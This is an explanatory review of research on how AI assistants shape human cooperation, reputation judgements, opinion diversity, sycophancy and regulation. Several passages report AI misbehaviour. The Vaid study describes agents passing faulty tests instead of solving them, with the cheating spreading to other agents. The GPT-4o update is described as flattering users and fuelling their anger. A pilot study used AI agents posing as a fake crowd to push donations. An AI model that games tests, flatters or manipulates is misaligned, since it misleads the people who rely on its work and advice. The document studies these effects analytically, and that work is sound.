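Assistants could change a population in more than one way at once, and the changes could add up or cancel out. For example, suppose willingness to cheat a stranger follows a bell curve, and only people more than two standard deviations above the current average cheat. The table shows how the number of cheaters would change if assistants made everyone slightly more willing to cheat, made people slightly more alike, or did both.

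| Effect of assistants | Share who cheat | Cheats per billion people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.28% | 22.8 million |
| Average rises by 0.1 SD | 2.87% | 28.7 million |
| Spread narrows by 5% | 1.76% | 17.6 million |
| Both | 2.28% | 22.8 million |

On its own, the first change would add about 6 million cheats, and the second would remove about 5 million. Together they cancel exactly, so a researcher who counted cheats would find no difference even though the average person had become less honest. The loss would appear at the other end of the scale, where the share of exceptionally scrupulous people, those more than two SDs below the old average, would fall from 2.28% to 1.35%.

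Changes of this size are realistic. Conlon and Schwardmann found that individual choices converged. If half of people leaned each way, and people within each half still differed from one another as much as before, that convergence would narrow the overall spread by about 5%.

The calculation assumes that the bell curve holds far from the average, where researchers have little data. It also assumes that assistants affect everyone equally and that the effect lasts until people are tempted to cheat. If assistants influenced only one person in ten, there would be 600,000 extra cheats rather than 6 million. The least realistic assumption is that each person decides alone, because people gossip, copy each other and retaliate.

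### Reputation and the judgement of others

Someone who helps a neighbour move house may never need a favour from that neighbour, but other people who hear about it become more willing to help the helper. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity. It depends on people judging who deserves help, which they can now ask an assistant to do for them. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) modelled mathematically what would happen if everyone did.

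In the model, a population of 100 repeatedly plays a donation game. In each round, one member (the donor) can give up some payoff to give another member five times as much. Everyone gains if everyone helps, but a donor who refuses keeps that payoff. Each member follows one of three strategies: always help, never help, or help only people with a good reputation. The other members watch and decide whether the donor now has a good or bad reputation.

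Members sometimes compare their earnings with someone else's and copy that person's strategy:

probability of copying = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(the other's average earnings − one's own))

The probability is one half if the two earn the same, and it approaches 1 as the other person's lead grows. Members also make occasional mistakes and sometimes switch strategy at random. The measure of cooperation is the long-run share of encounters in which the donor helps.

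The result depends on the norm members use to judge donors. Under all four norms in the table, helping someone with a good reputation is good and refusing to help them is bad. The norms differ in how donors are judged for helping or refusing someone with a bad reputation.

| Norm | Helping a bad person is | Refusing a bad person is | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | About 0.96 |
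| Simple standing | Good | Good | About 0.75 |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | About 0.51 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | About 0.24 |

Shunning does worst because donors who meet someone with a bad reputation get a bad reputation themselves, whether or not they help, so a few mistakes can ruin many reputations. Under image scoring, people who refuse to help a freeloader damage their own reputations because they look like freeloaders too. Stern judging lets people refuse to help freeloaders without this damage.

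Pires and colleagues tested which norms language models apply by giving 21 models 43,200 short scenarios. In each, one person helped or refused to help another whose reputation was stated, and the model had to call the first person good or bad. Nearly all the models agreed about how to treat people with good reputations. When the other person had a bad reputation, most models approved of helping but disagreed about refusing. This put them between image scoring, which judges such refusals bad, and simple standing, which judges them good, with cooperation between about 0.5 and 0.75.

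Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. GPT-4o's norm resembled simple standing but produced little cooperation, because the model sometimes rated people as good after they had refused to help someone good. Small flaws in a norm can therefore have large effects once everyone uses it.

These results assume that everyone agrees on each person's reputation. When people form their opinions privately, stern judging goes from the best norm to the worst. Suppose Ana refuses to help Carl. Beth thinks Carl is a freeloader, so she approves. Dev thinks well of Carl, so he disapproves. If Ana had helped, Beth would have disapproved and Dev would have approved. Either way, their disagreement about Carl leads to a disagreement about Ana, and then about whoever deals with her next.

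A short calculation shows how this builds up. Let *q* be the probability that two observers disagree about someone, and suppose each of them misremembers 1% of verdicts. In about 2% of cases exactly one of them makes a mistake, which turns agreement into disagreement or the reverse. Under stern judging, after each round of verdicts,

new *q* = 0.98*q* + 0.02(1 − *q*)

If the two observers start in complete agreement, their rate of disagreement, *q*, reaches about 43% after 50 rounds and keeps approaching 50%. At 50%, their opinions match no more often than chance, so good conduct no longer leads to a good reputation and people no longer benefit from helping. Under image scoring, *q* stays at about 2%, because nobody's verdict on Ana depends on what they think of Carl. In the researchers' model, Llama 3.3 70B's norm produced almost no cooperation when reputations were private, while Claude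 3.5 Haiku's norm, which was close to image scoring, still produced a moderate amount.

Assistants could make reputations either more public or more private. If everyone asked the same assistant about the same facts, they would get the same verdict. But if two people who have quarrelled each give an assistant their own version, they may get opposite verdicts and pass them on to their friends. In this model, an assistant that judged harshly after hearing one side would do more damage than one that applied a cruder rule consistently.

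The 21 AI models date from early 2025 or before, so these results do not show which norms current assistants apply. In most model families, later versions moved from image scoring towards simple standing. That shift helps cooperation when reputations are public but makes it more fragile when they are private. The modelled population also contains no real people, and its members all consult one assistant and fully accept its verdict. The 0.96 and 0.24 are therefore not forecasts, but the population model does identify a risk that studies of individual users would miss.

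### Effects on people who do not use assistants

People who never open ChatGPT may still act differently because others might be using it. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) tested this in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI* with 241 people from the University of Bonn's volunteer pool. Each participant had 20 tokens and played a public goods game once in a group of four. Some learned that nobody in their group could use AI. Others could not use it themselves but learned that some of their group might use it.

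People whose fellow players might use AI contributed 7.39 tokens on average, 22% less than the 9.53 the others contributed. The paper's figure of 29% is the same gap divided by the lower number. The researchers had predicted a fall and used a one-sided test, which gave a *p*-value of 0.042. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, so the result could still be due to chance.

They found a similar fall in a team game where the reward depended on the lowest effort any player put in. Effort fell from 12.6 hours to 10.4 out of a possible 20. They had expected it to rise, because they thought people would trust AI-assisted players to see that everyone gains from working hard.

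In the public goods game, when other players might use AI, participants' estimate of how much those players would consider appropriate to contribute fell clearly, from 8.64 tokens to 6.61. Participants also felt less close to these players, but did not expect them to contribute significantly less. They may therefore have given less because they thought the group expected less of them, not because they feared exploitation.

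Some suspicion of AI-assisted players was reasonable. When the researchers asked ChatGPT 5.3 Instant for advice on the game 100 times, it recommended contributing nothing 95 times. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing 43 times and contributing the full 20 tokens 54 times. But the participants did not know what advice anyone had received, or whether anyone had asked for it, so an assistant's reputation for selfish advice could reduce cooperation even if nobody used the assistant.

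People may also punish those who use AI. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) paid people a bonus of up to £1 for counting emojis in five pictures, and let most of them look up an AI's answers. They then gave 491 British adults 40p each and told them how often someone else had used the AI. Every penny these adults spent destroyed 5p of that person's bonus, and nobody gained from it.

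On average, they destroyed 36% of the bonus of people who had used the AI for all five pictures, compared with about 10% for people who had no access to it. The share destroyed rose steadily with each extra use. People who said they had not used the AI lost slightly more (11.5%) than people whose records showed they had not (9.7%), so denying use did not fully protect them.

The task may have encouraged this hostility. Copying an AI's count of emojis looks like getting paid for nothing, but using an assistant to write a clearer letter may not look that way. Participants also judged 13 cases in a row that differed mainly in AI use, which made it hard to overlook. People who often used AI themselves increased their punishment less as the other person's AI use rose, which suggests that the hostility could fade as AI use becomes ordinary.

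When people can see how a group behaves, the presence of AI seems to matter much less. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put 236 people into groups of three with a computer-controlled fourth player. They told some groups that this player was human and others that it was an AI. The groups played ten rounds of a public goods game with 100 tokens a round, and after each round the players saw only the group's total contribution.

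The label changed average contributions by 0.4 tokens, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens. The researchers had not planned that test in advance, and 19% of participants doubted what they were told about their group, but excluding the doubters did not change the main result. The fourth player was also an AI acting for itself rather than a person using an assistant. Even so, the contrast with the Bonn experiment suggests that suspicion has the most effect when people must decide before seeing how others behave.

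The results also give a rough idea of how far a change in behaviour can spread within a group. Participants contributed about 1.4 tokens more in the next round when the others had contributed ten more on average, and 2.8 more when they had contributed ten more themselves. Suppose an assistant persuaded every member of such a group to contribute one extra token each round. Habit alone would eventually raise each member's contribution per round by about 1.4 tokens, and habit and imitation together by about 1.7. Imitation would add roughly a quarter to the effect, which is far too little to make contributions keep rising.

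Bad behaviour did not always spread to the rest of the group. A fourth player who contributed nothing in any round did not significantly reduce what the others gave, perhaps because its behaviour was hard to detect from the total.

### Whether behaviour and opinions spread

Kindness might spread further when people can see who was kind and why. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, tested this on 2,442 Reddit users who did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers gave most of them an award worth $1, with a message that praised their logic, empathy or integrity, or said they had won a lottery. The message came from an account that looked human or one openly identified as a bot.

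Over the next 12 hours, the awards did not make recipients more active than users who got nothing. Their later posts mostly did not attract more votes or replies either, so there was little sign that the kindness spread. Recipients of a lottery award from a bot posted less, and people praised for their integrity by an apparent human got more votes on their posts. But the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for them, so these two results could be due to chance.

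An earlier Reddit experiment with larger groups found that awards increased people's contributions, so this experiment may have missed a small effect. The bots here were also much simpler than AI assistants, and a badge is very different from an hour of personal advice. Still, the experiment shows that a small kindness from a machine does not always lead to further acts of kindness.

The largest study of how assistants affect group opinion used language models in place of people. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 discussions of statements such as "Parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children". The simulated people rated each statement on a five-point scale. Over seven rounds, they exchanged ratings and reasons with their contacts and, in most versions, with an assistant. The researchers then compared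 each group's average rating with that of a similar group without an assistant.

A neutral assistant moved the average by 0.07 points in groups with varied views and 0.12 points in like-minded groups. The researchers attribute the difference to like-minded people reinforcing one another's opinions, so that a neutral assistant gives them something they would not otherwise hear. The effect was largest when the assistant had a profile of the person and did not stay neutral. In varied groups, an assistant that had a profile and was told to disagree moved the average by 0.21 points.

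These numbers are hard to interpret. The researchers averaged the size of each difference and ignored its direction, so small chance differences between groups would produce an average above zero even if the assistant had no effect. A language model playing a person may also give more weight to the last few opinions in its prompt than a real person would. Grisold and Schneider present their results as hypotheses for others to test, and the one about like-minded groups would be a good one to test first.

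Cheating spread quickly in 17 experiments on a total of 20,111 AI agents, again with no human participants. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave the agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and instructed them not to write code just to pass it. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated by doing so. When they saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% did.

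Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of other agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent cheated to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share stayed at 12%.

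The rule-breaking did not always spread. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In smaller teams, one model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test every time.

These results matter for delegation, because an agent that is honest when it works alone may not stay honest among other people's agents. They are weaker evidence about people, because a teammate's cheat gave the agents working code for a test they could not pass honestly, whereas someone who sees a colleague pad an expense claim already knew how to do it. Approval also affected how often the agents copied a cheat, as it often affects people. A note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

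### When millions of people get similar advice

People who consult the same adviser can end up acting alike even if they never meet. Converging on expert opinion may reduce conflict, but it also removes the protection people get from making different mistakes.

Suppose many people estimate how much good a charity does, and each estimate is typically wrong by 10 points. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the average of 10,000 estimates is wrong by only about 0.1. If any two people's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then for *N* people

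typical error of the average = 10 × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *N*)

A correlation of 0.04 between people's errors would be almost impossible to notice in any two of them, but it would keep the error of the average at 2 or more, however many people took part. An assistant that introduced such a correlation could make the public's combined estimate worse even if it made each person's estimate more accurate.

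Using assistants from several companies may not solve this. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that in simulated financial markets, the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more alike than those of two weaker models from the same company. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) cites other research in which models' errors also became more alike as the models became more capable. More capable models may make fewer mistakes, but those that remain would be more likely to affect everyone at once.

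People reasoning alike can also cause trouble when nobody has made a mistake. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) discusses the El Farol problem, in which people want to go to a bar only if it won't be too crowded. Suppose 100 people each decide whether to visit a bar that holds 60. If each independently has a 60% chance of going, attendance will usually be between 50 and 70. If they all follow the same reasoning from the same information, either nobody goes or all 100 do. Something similar could happen with donations after a flood if every assistant sent donors to the same relief fund and the others got nothing.

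In other situations people do better by acting alike, as *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) points out. In the Bonn experiment's team game, for example, four players who all followed Gemini's usual advice to put in the full 20 hours would earn 32 coins each. If one of them instead followed ChatGPT's usual advice to put in nothing, that player would earn 20 coins and the other three would earn nothing. If all four followed ChatGPT's advice, they would earn 20 coins each, so with either one as the only adviser, no player would be left without coins.

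Some of the little evidence from real behaviour comes from financial markets. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites research which found that orders for shares in hard-to-assess firms became more one-sided after ChatGPT was launched. This would happen if investors relied on the same few models, but it does not prove that they did. Gary Gensler warned about this kind of herding when he chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

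AI agents may follow the crowd more readily than people do. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes 13 experiments based on Music Lab, a study in which people chose songs by unknown bands. The agents were generally more likely than people to favour songs that were already popular, and less consistent in correcting a misleading start. Reasoning models herded less, but did not reliably correct themselves either. The comparison with people is imperfect because the agents read lyrics instead of listening to songs, and each group of agents was made up of copies of one model.

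Research on writing has found a loss of variety too. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but more alike as a group. Each writer had a good reason to use ChatGPT, so none had an incentive to prevent the loss of variety.

How people use an assistant can affect how alike their work becomes. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people wrote metaphors with or without AI. The metaphors became more alike when the AI supplied the ideas, but their variety stayed close to normal when people had the ideas and the AI only refined them. Something similar may apply to moral decisions. Someone who asks how to word an apology has already decided to make one, while someone who asks what to do about a quarrel may get the same plan as thousands of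 others.

People can also sound more alike without thinking more alike. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) studied code submitted to data-science contests on Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. The code became more similar in wording, and more contestants picked 42, a long-standing programmers' joke, as their arbitrary starting number. But their approaches to the problems did not become more similar. However, contestants compete to find a better method than their rivals, and most people who ask for personal advice have no such reason to be original.

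Some uniformity is useful. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) notes that shared conventions make writing clearer and reduce errors. It also does no harm if a million complaint letters all begin politely. Uniformity is more dangerous if people all develop the same blind spot about whom they have wronged or who needs help, because nobody would be left to point it out.

### Why nobody has measured the total effect

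Comparing people who use assistants with people who don't can give a misleading estimate of the assistants' effect, because people choose whether to use them and non-users may change too. Suppose assistants reduce users' contributions to good causes by 10%, and suspicion of AI reduces non-users' contributions by 8%. A comparison of the two groups would find a gap of about 2% and miss most of the harm. Choosing the users at random would not solve this if the control group lived among them.

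Comparing a whole society before and after assistants arrived can't easily separate their effects from those of other events. ChatGPT spread while countries were also dealing with inflation, elections and the aftermath of the Covid-19 pandemic, any of which could have changed how people treated one another.

Studies also need to last long enough for researchers to see people adapt. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Shirado and others in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to give way to each other. The researchers varied the automatic help with braking and steering, then switched it off and kept watching. They found effects on reciprocity that they would have missed by measuring only how well people drove with the help.

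A convincing trial would randomise whole communities, such as schools, workplaces or towns. It could give an assistant to nobody in some towns, a quarter of people in others and three quarters in the rest. Comparing non-users across these towns would show how other people's use affected them. Researchers would need to record, over a year or more, behaviour such as giving to charity, repaying debts and settling disputes, and to check whether any gains came at the expense of people outside the community.

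The trial would have to be very large because people in the same town tend to resemble one another. If each town has *m* participants and the correlation between two people from the same town is *r*, then

effective number of participants = actual number ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

A trial with 100 towns, 1,000 people in each and a within-town correlation of 0.02 would provide only as much information as one with about 4,800 unrelated people. If half the towns had assistants, the trial could reliably detect an average effect of about 0.08 SD. It would probably miss an effect of 0.03 SD, which would still mean about 1.7 million more cheats per billion people on the assumptions in the first table.

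More than a billion people already use assistants, so researchers would also struggle to find towns without them. A company could more easily assign different versions of its assistant to different regions at random and compare how people in each region treated one another. This would show whether changing an assistant's design affects that treatment, but not whether society would be better off without assistants.

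## Which design and deployment choices change the outcome

A company can change an assistant for all its users at once. It chooses how to train the model, what the assistant remembers, which written rules it should follow and how the product earns money. Researchers have tested some of these choices in experiments. For others, the main evidence is companies' accounts of their own mistakes.

### Training on users' ratings

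ChatGPT users can give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how those ratings can shape the model. Late in training, the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's rules and liked by users. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

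A made-up example shows why the weights matter. Someone asks whether they were wrong to miss a friend's wedding. A frank reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w*,

total score = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

The frank reply scores higher as long as *w* is below 0.4. At 0.3 it leads 0.74 to 0.69, but at 0.5 it trails 0.70 to 0.75. A moderate change in one weight can therefore reverse which reply the training rewards, even if nobody at the company wants a more flattering model.

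On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could affect the people around them.

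OpenAI's checks before release did not prevent this. Its automated tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test that gave the new version to a small number of users, but none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users who liked it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

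This is a company's early assessment of its own failure. Several things changed at once, so it can't show how much of the problem came from the ratings. Training on people's preferences does not always have this result. When Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose between replies, the share of disempowering replies changed little.

A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so ignoring ratings would discard useful information. OpenAI instead promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B results were good. Later models have improved on some measures. In the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5 scored about a third as high as GPT-4o for harmful behaviour. But all 102 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

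### Warmth

An assistant can be friendly without agreeing with the user. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their flattering, neutral and challenging assistants the same instructions on tone and varied only how they treated the user's views. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone did no more harm than a neutral one when the assistant gave the same verdict.

Training a model to be warm is riskier, because it can also change the model's verdict. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers trained five models on ordinary replies that had been rewritten in a warmer style, under instructions to preserve all factual details. The warmer models still had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They also agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when users said they were sad.

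Warmth and agreement may be linked in the text that models learn from, since people comforting a friend seldom correct them. The rewriting instructions may also have strengthened the link by calling for replies that reassured users and validated their feelings. A developer could try training on kind replies that also correct the user's mistakes.

Users would lose some comfort if assistants stopped validating them. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a flattering assistant or a neutral one. The flattering assistant was rated 0.54 SD higher for emotional support and 0.73 SD higher for recognising users' strengths, but no higher for practical advice and new perspectives. Most people may not need much comfort from an AI, though those with nobody close to them would lose more. In a separate study of 228 people, participants wanted emotional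 support far more from someone close to them than from an AI (0.77 SD), and wanted information about equally from both.

### Memory and personalisation

Personalisation means adapting an assistant's answers to what it knows or remembers about the user. Grisold and Schneider summarise two 2026 papers on how this affects agreement. Jain, Park and colleagues found that personalisation makes models agree with users more, and that the largest increases came with memory profiles (stored summaries of what an assistant has learned about a user). Kelley and Riedl found that personalisation made models more emotionally validating and deferential, but that its effect on whether a model kept its position seemed to depend on the model's role.

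A stored profile of the user gives the model more of the user's opinions to agree with. If it records that the user thinks their sister is selfish, the model starts from that opinion the next time the user asks about her, and the user may not realise that they supplied it months ago. A profile could also help, because an assistant that remembers four similar quarrels with four different people could point out the pattern. Turning memory off would prevent both the harm and the benefit, and users would have to explain their circumstances every time.

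OpenAI's experience with memory is more mixed than the research. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, the company said that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Users can also come to feel closer to an assistant that doesn't remember past chats. Ibrahim and colleagues erased the chat history after each conversation, yet people still felt slightly more understood by the AI as the three weeks went on.

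Personalisation also weakens the argument that assistants bring people together by giving everyone much the same answer. If two people with opposite politics get answers fitted to their profiles, they lose the shared source of facts that was supposed to reduce their disagreement. A company could limit the damage by letting memory affect examples and practical details, but not judgements about disputed facts or who was at fault. This would be hard to enforce, because a model uses everything in its prompt at once.

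### Written rules for models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents describing how their models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Models should also not tell people what they want to hear (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

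*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to quarrels, in which OpenAI warns against both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what a person really wants. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. Under this guidance, the model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made.

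Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out similar aims and goes further on honesty. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as claiming to love an unwanted gift. It should also avoid sycophancy and should not encourage reliance that people would not endorse on reflection. Because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to help people weigh evidence and to avoid making their views more alike.

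Neither company asks its model to represent everyone's interests equally. In a negotiation, for example, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side without arguing for them. Its honesty rules apply only to what Claude sincerely asserts, so whether Claude should help a user mislead somebody else falls under separate rules on avoiding harm. If a man selling a damaged car asks for an advert that leaves out the accident, Claude has to weigh the harm to the buyer, and reasonable readers of the constitution could disagree about what it should do.

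Mowshowitz similarly criticises the new Model Spec because many of its added examples have answers that almost any principle would support, so they teach a model little about cases where the values conflict. He also regrets that OpenAI retired its guidance on loving humanity as a matter of style.

Publishing rules for a model doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. OpenAI admits that its current models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version, according to Constantin. Anthropic accepts that Claude may fall short of its constitution, and promises to report where it does so in the documents published with new models. Using its own classifier, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which users sought guidance. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* compares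 the constitution with the research on quarrels and argues that a flattering system is "doing what it was designed to do". If so, rewriting the constitution will achieve little unless the training also changes.

Publishing the rules still has value, because outsiders can point to a specific breach. When GPT-4o flattered its users, nobody had to argue about whether OpenAI had intended it. But the companies decide what the documents contain, although Constantin reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance in the new Model Spec. An article in Lawfare argues that calling Anthropic's document a constitution exaggerates its legitimacy and obscures who has the power to shape the model. Businesses that build on these models can also change many of the defaults. OpenAI sets firm limits mainly where it thinks people need protection, and a rule against flattery may not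 be one of those limits.

### Nudging people towards good behaviour

A company might deliberately use an AI assistant to make people more generous. *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (Feng, Song et al., 2025) tested one method on 29 people. Participants read about Save the Children and said how much of their $5 payment they would donate. They then joined a group chat with five AI agents that argued for donating, and chose again. Some participants chatted with agents given a similar age, gender, ethnicity and occupation to their own, and the rest chatted with agents given different identities.

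| | Average gift before | Average gift after | Share who raised their gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents similar to the participant | $0.23 | $1.04 | 8 of 13 |
| Agents different from the participant | $0.16 | $0.38 | 4 of 16 |

This pilot is too small to support much. Feng and colleagues report that similar agents persuaded significantly more people to raise their gifts, but an exact test, which suits small samples better, gives a *p*-value of about 0.07. Every participant talked to agents, so some might have given more the second time only because the researchers had asked them twice. However, the donations were real money that came out of participants' pay.

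In their comments, four participants said they had felt pressure to donate. One said, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same." The "others" were five agents that the researchers had set up to favour donating, so their agreement gave participants no information about what real people do or whether the charity was any good. Feng and colleagues warn that someone could use the same technique to reinforce harmful norms or push people into decisions against their interests.

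Defenders of nudging can point out that an assistant influences people whatever it does. If someone asks how much to give, the assistant has to mention some considerations before others, and listing the benefits of keeping the money is no more neutral than describing what the charity does. Charities already tell potential donors how much other people gave. Many people who gave a dollar after some encouragement would later be glad they did.

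Even so, a good result does not make the method acceptable. Anthropic defines manipulation as influencing people through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency, whatever the purpose. On that definition, accurate information about malaria deaths is legitimate and a made-up crowd is hard to defend, even if both raise the same amount for charity. People also disagree about which ends are good. A company that nudges users towards charity could also nudge them away from a disruptive protest, and sincerely regard both as prosocial. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's aim, but that the company does not want its models to pursue that aim on their own initiative.

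Secret nudging could also backfire. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, users of the covertly slanted assistant were less willing to keep using it. If people found out that their assistant had been secretly trying to make them more generous, they might also stop trusting the facts it gives them.

Letting users choose the nudge can reduce the objection. Someone who knows they have a temper could tell an assistant to make them consider the other person's side before it drafts an angry message. A divided group can agree to use an AI mediator. But the people who would benefit most are probably the least likely to turn such a feature on.

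### Advertising, age limits and the design of the product

The same model can have different effects depending on the product around it. Brady and Finkel expect advertising to make assistants more agreeable, because it rewards companies for keeping people chatting. Subscriptions don't fully remove this incentive, because people cancel products they stop using. The bigger danger is probably the measure a company uses to choose between versions. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people consistently found the flattering assistant more helpful than the neutral one, felt better after talking to it and said they were more likely to act on its advice. They also became less satisfied with their friends, but a company that compared the assistants only on the first three measures would not notice this and would release the flattering one.

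No published study seems to have compared the same assistant with and without advertising, so advertising's effect on flattery is still a prediction. Banning advertisements would remove money that helps pay for free access, and some users turn to an assistant because they can't afford a professional.

Age limits rest on the idea that young people are easier to influence or have more to lose. Surveys cited by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that 12% of American teenagers use chatbots for personal support. But the main experiments on flattery recruited adults, so nobody knows whether flattery affects a 14-year-old's friendships more than an adult's. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be over 18 but accepts that some minors will use it anyway. Stricter checks would require collecting identity documents or guessing ages from conversations, and would sometimes lock out adults. Teenagers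 who lose access to one assistant may also switch to a less careful one.

The evidence for changing delegation interfaces is stronger. In the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people were far more honest when they had to write explicit rules for a machine than when they only set a dial. A company could therefore ask users to spell out what an agent may and may not do, or show them each important message before the agent sends it. This would slow delegation, and people may start to approve every preview without reading it. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's new rules forbid a model from getting around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step, but now let users override the rule about controlling and reporting side effects.

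Assistants can also encourage people to turn to one another. Anthropic wants Claude to support people who rely on it emotionally while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support. This could help offset the small loss of human contact that Zhao and colleagues found. But a generic suggestion to talk to friends is easy to ignore, and a lonely person may take it as a rejection. People who had just used the flattering assistant were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about their problem enough, so a suggestion at the end of a long, affirming conversation may come too late. A company could cheaply test a more specific suggestion by having the assistant encourage a random half of users to talk to a particular person they have mentioned, then asking all users a week later whom they had talked to.

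### What the law requires

Lawmakers have concentrated on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, and on the most severe harms. New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires operators of AI companions to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human. California's law, SB 243, followed in January 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must publish their procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also suggest a break every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

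California law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. That could include a general-purpose assistant with memory, though the law exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service.

These measures may save lives, but they would do little about quarrels. Users can be reminded that the adviser is a machine without learning that it has heard only one side. Cheng and colleagues found that labelling a reply as AI-written did not significantly change how much the flattery affected people.

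Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban could apply to an assistant that tricks people into a ruinous investment. It would rarely apply to ordinary sycophancy, because making people slightly less likely to apologise to a relative is unlikely to count as significant harm, even if it affects millions of people.

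A law against sycophancy would be hard to write because regulators would have to define how much agreement the facts warrant. Requiring companies to test for sycophancy and publish the results, much as Cheng and colleagues propose, would avoid that problem. But it would also give companies a reason to do well on the chosen test, whether or not their assistants were less sycophantic elsewhere.

### Whether companies have reason to choose well

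Companies would have little reason to reduce flattery if users always preferred it. The evidence for this preference is strongest in personal conversations, where just over half of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose the flattering assistant over a neutral and a challenging one. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. People therefore seem able to recognise frank advice, but most still don't choose it for personal matters.

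Customers who pay for accuracy give developers a reason to limit sycophancy. A law firm loses money if its assistant agrees that a weak case is strong, and a programmer soon notices when code the assistant praised doesn't run. Conlon and Schwardmann's results on economic decisions are consistent with this. Users slightly disliked extra flattery and cared much more about having a more capable model, and sycophancy had not risen since 2024.

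Businesses' demand for accuracy may not protect people who ask about a quarrel. A company can train one model to be rigorous about contracts and still give its consumer app a more agreeable personality. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. Accuracy also has no obvious meaning when the question is whether to forgive someone, so an assistant could be accurate enough for law firms and still take the user's side in a family quarrel.

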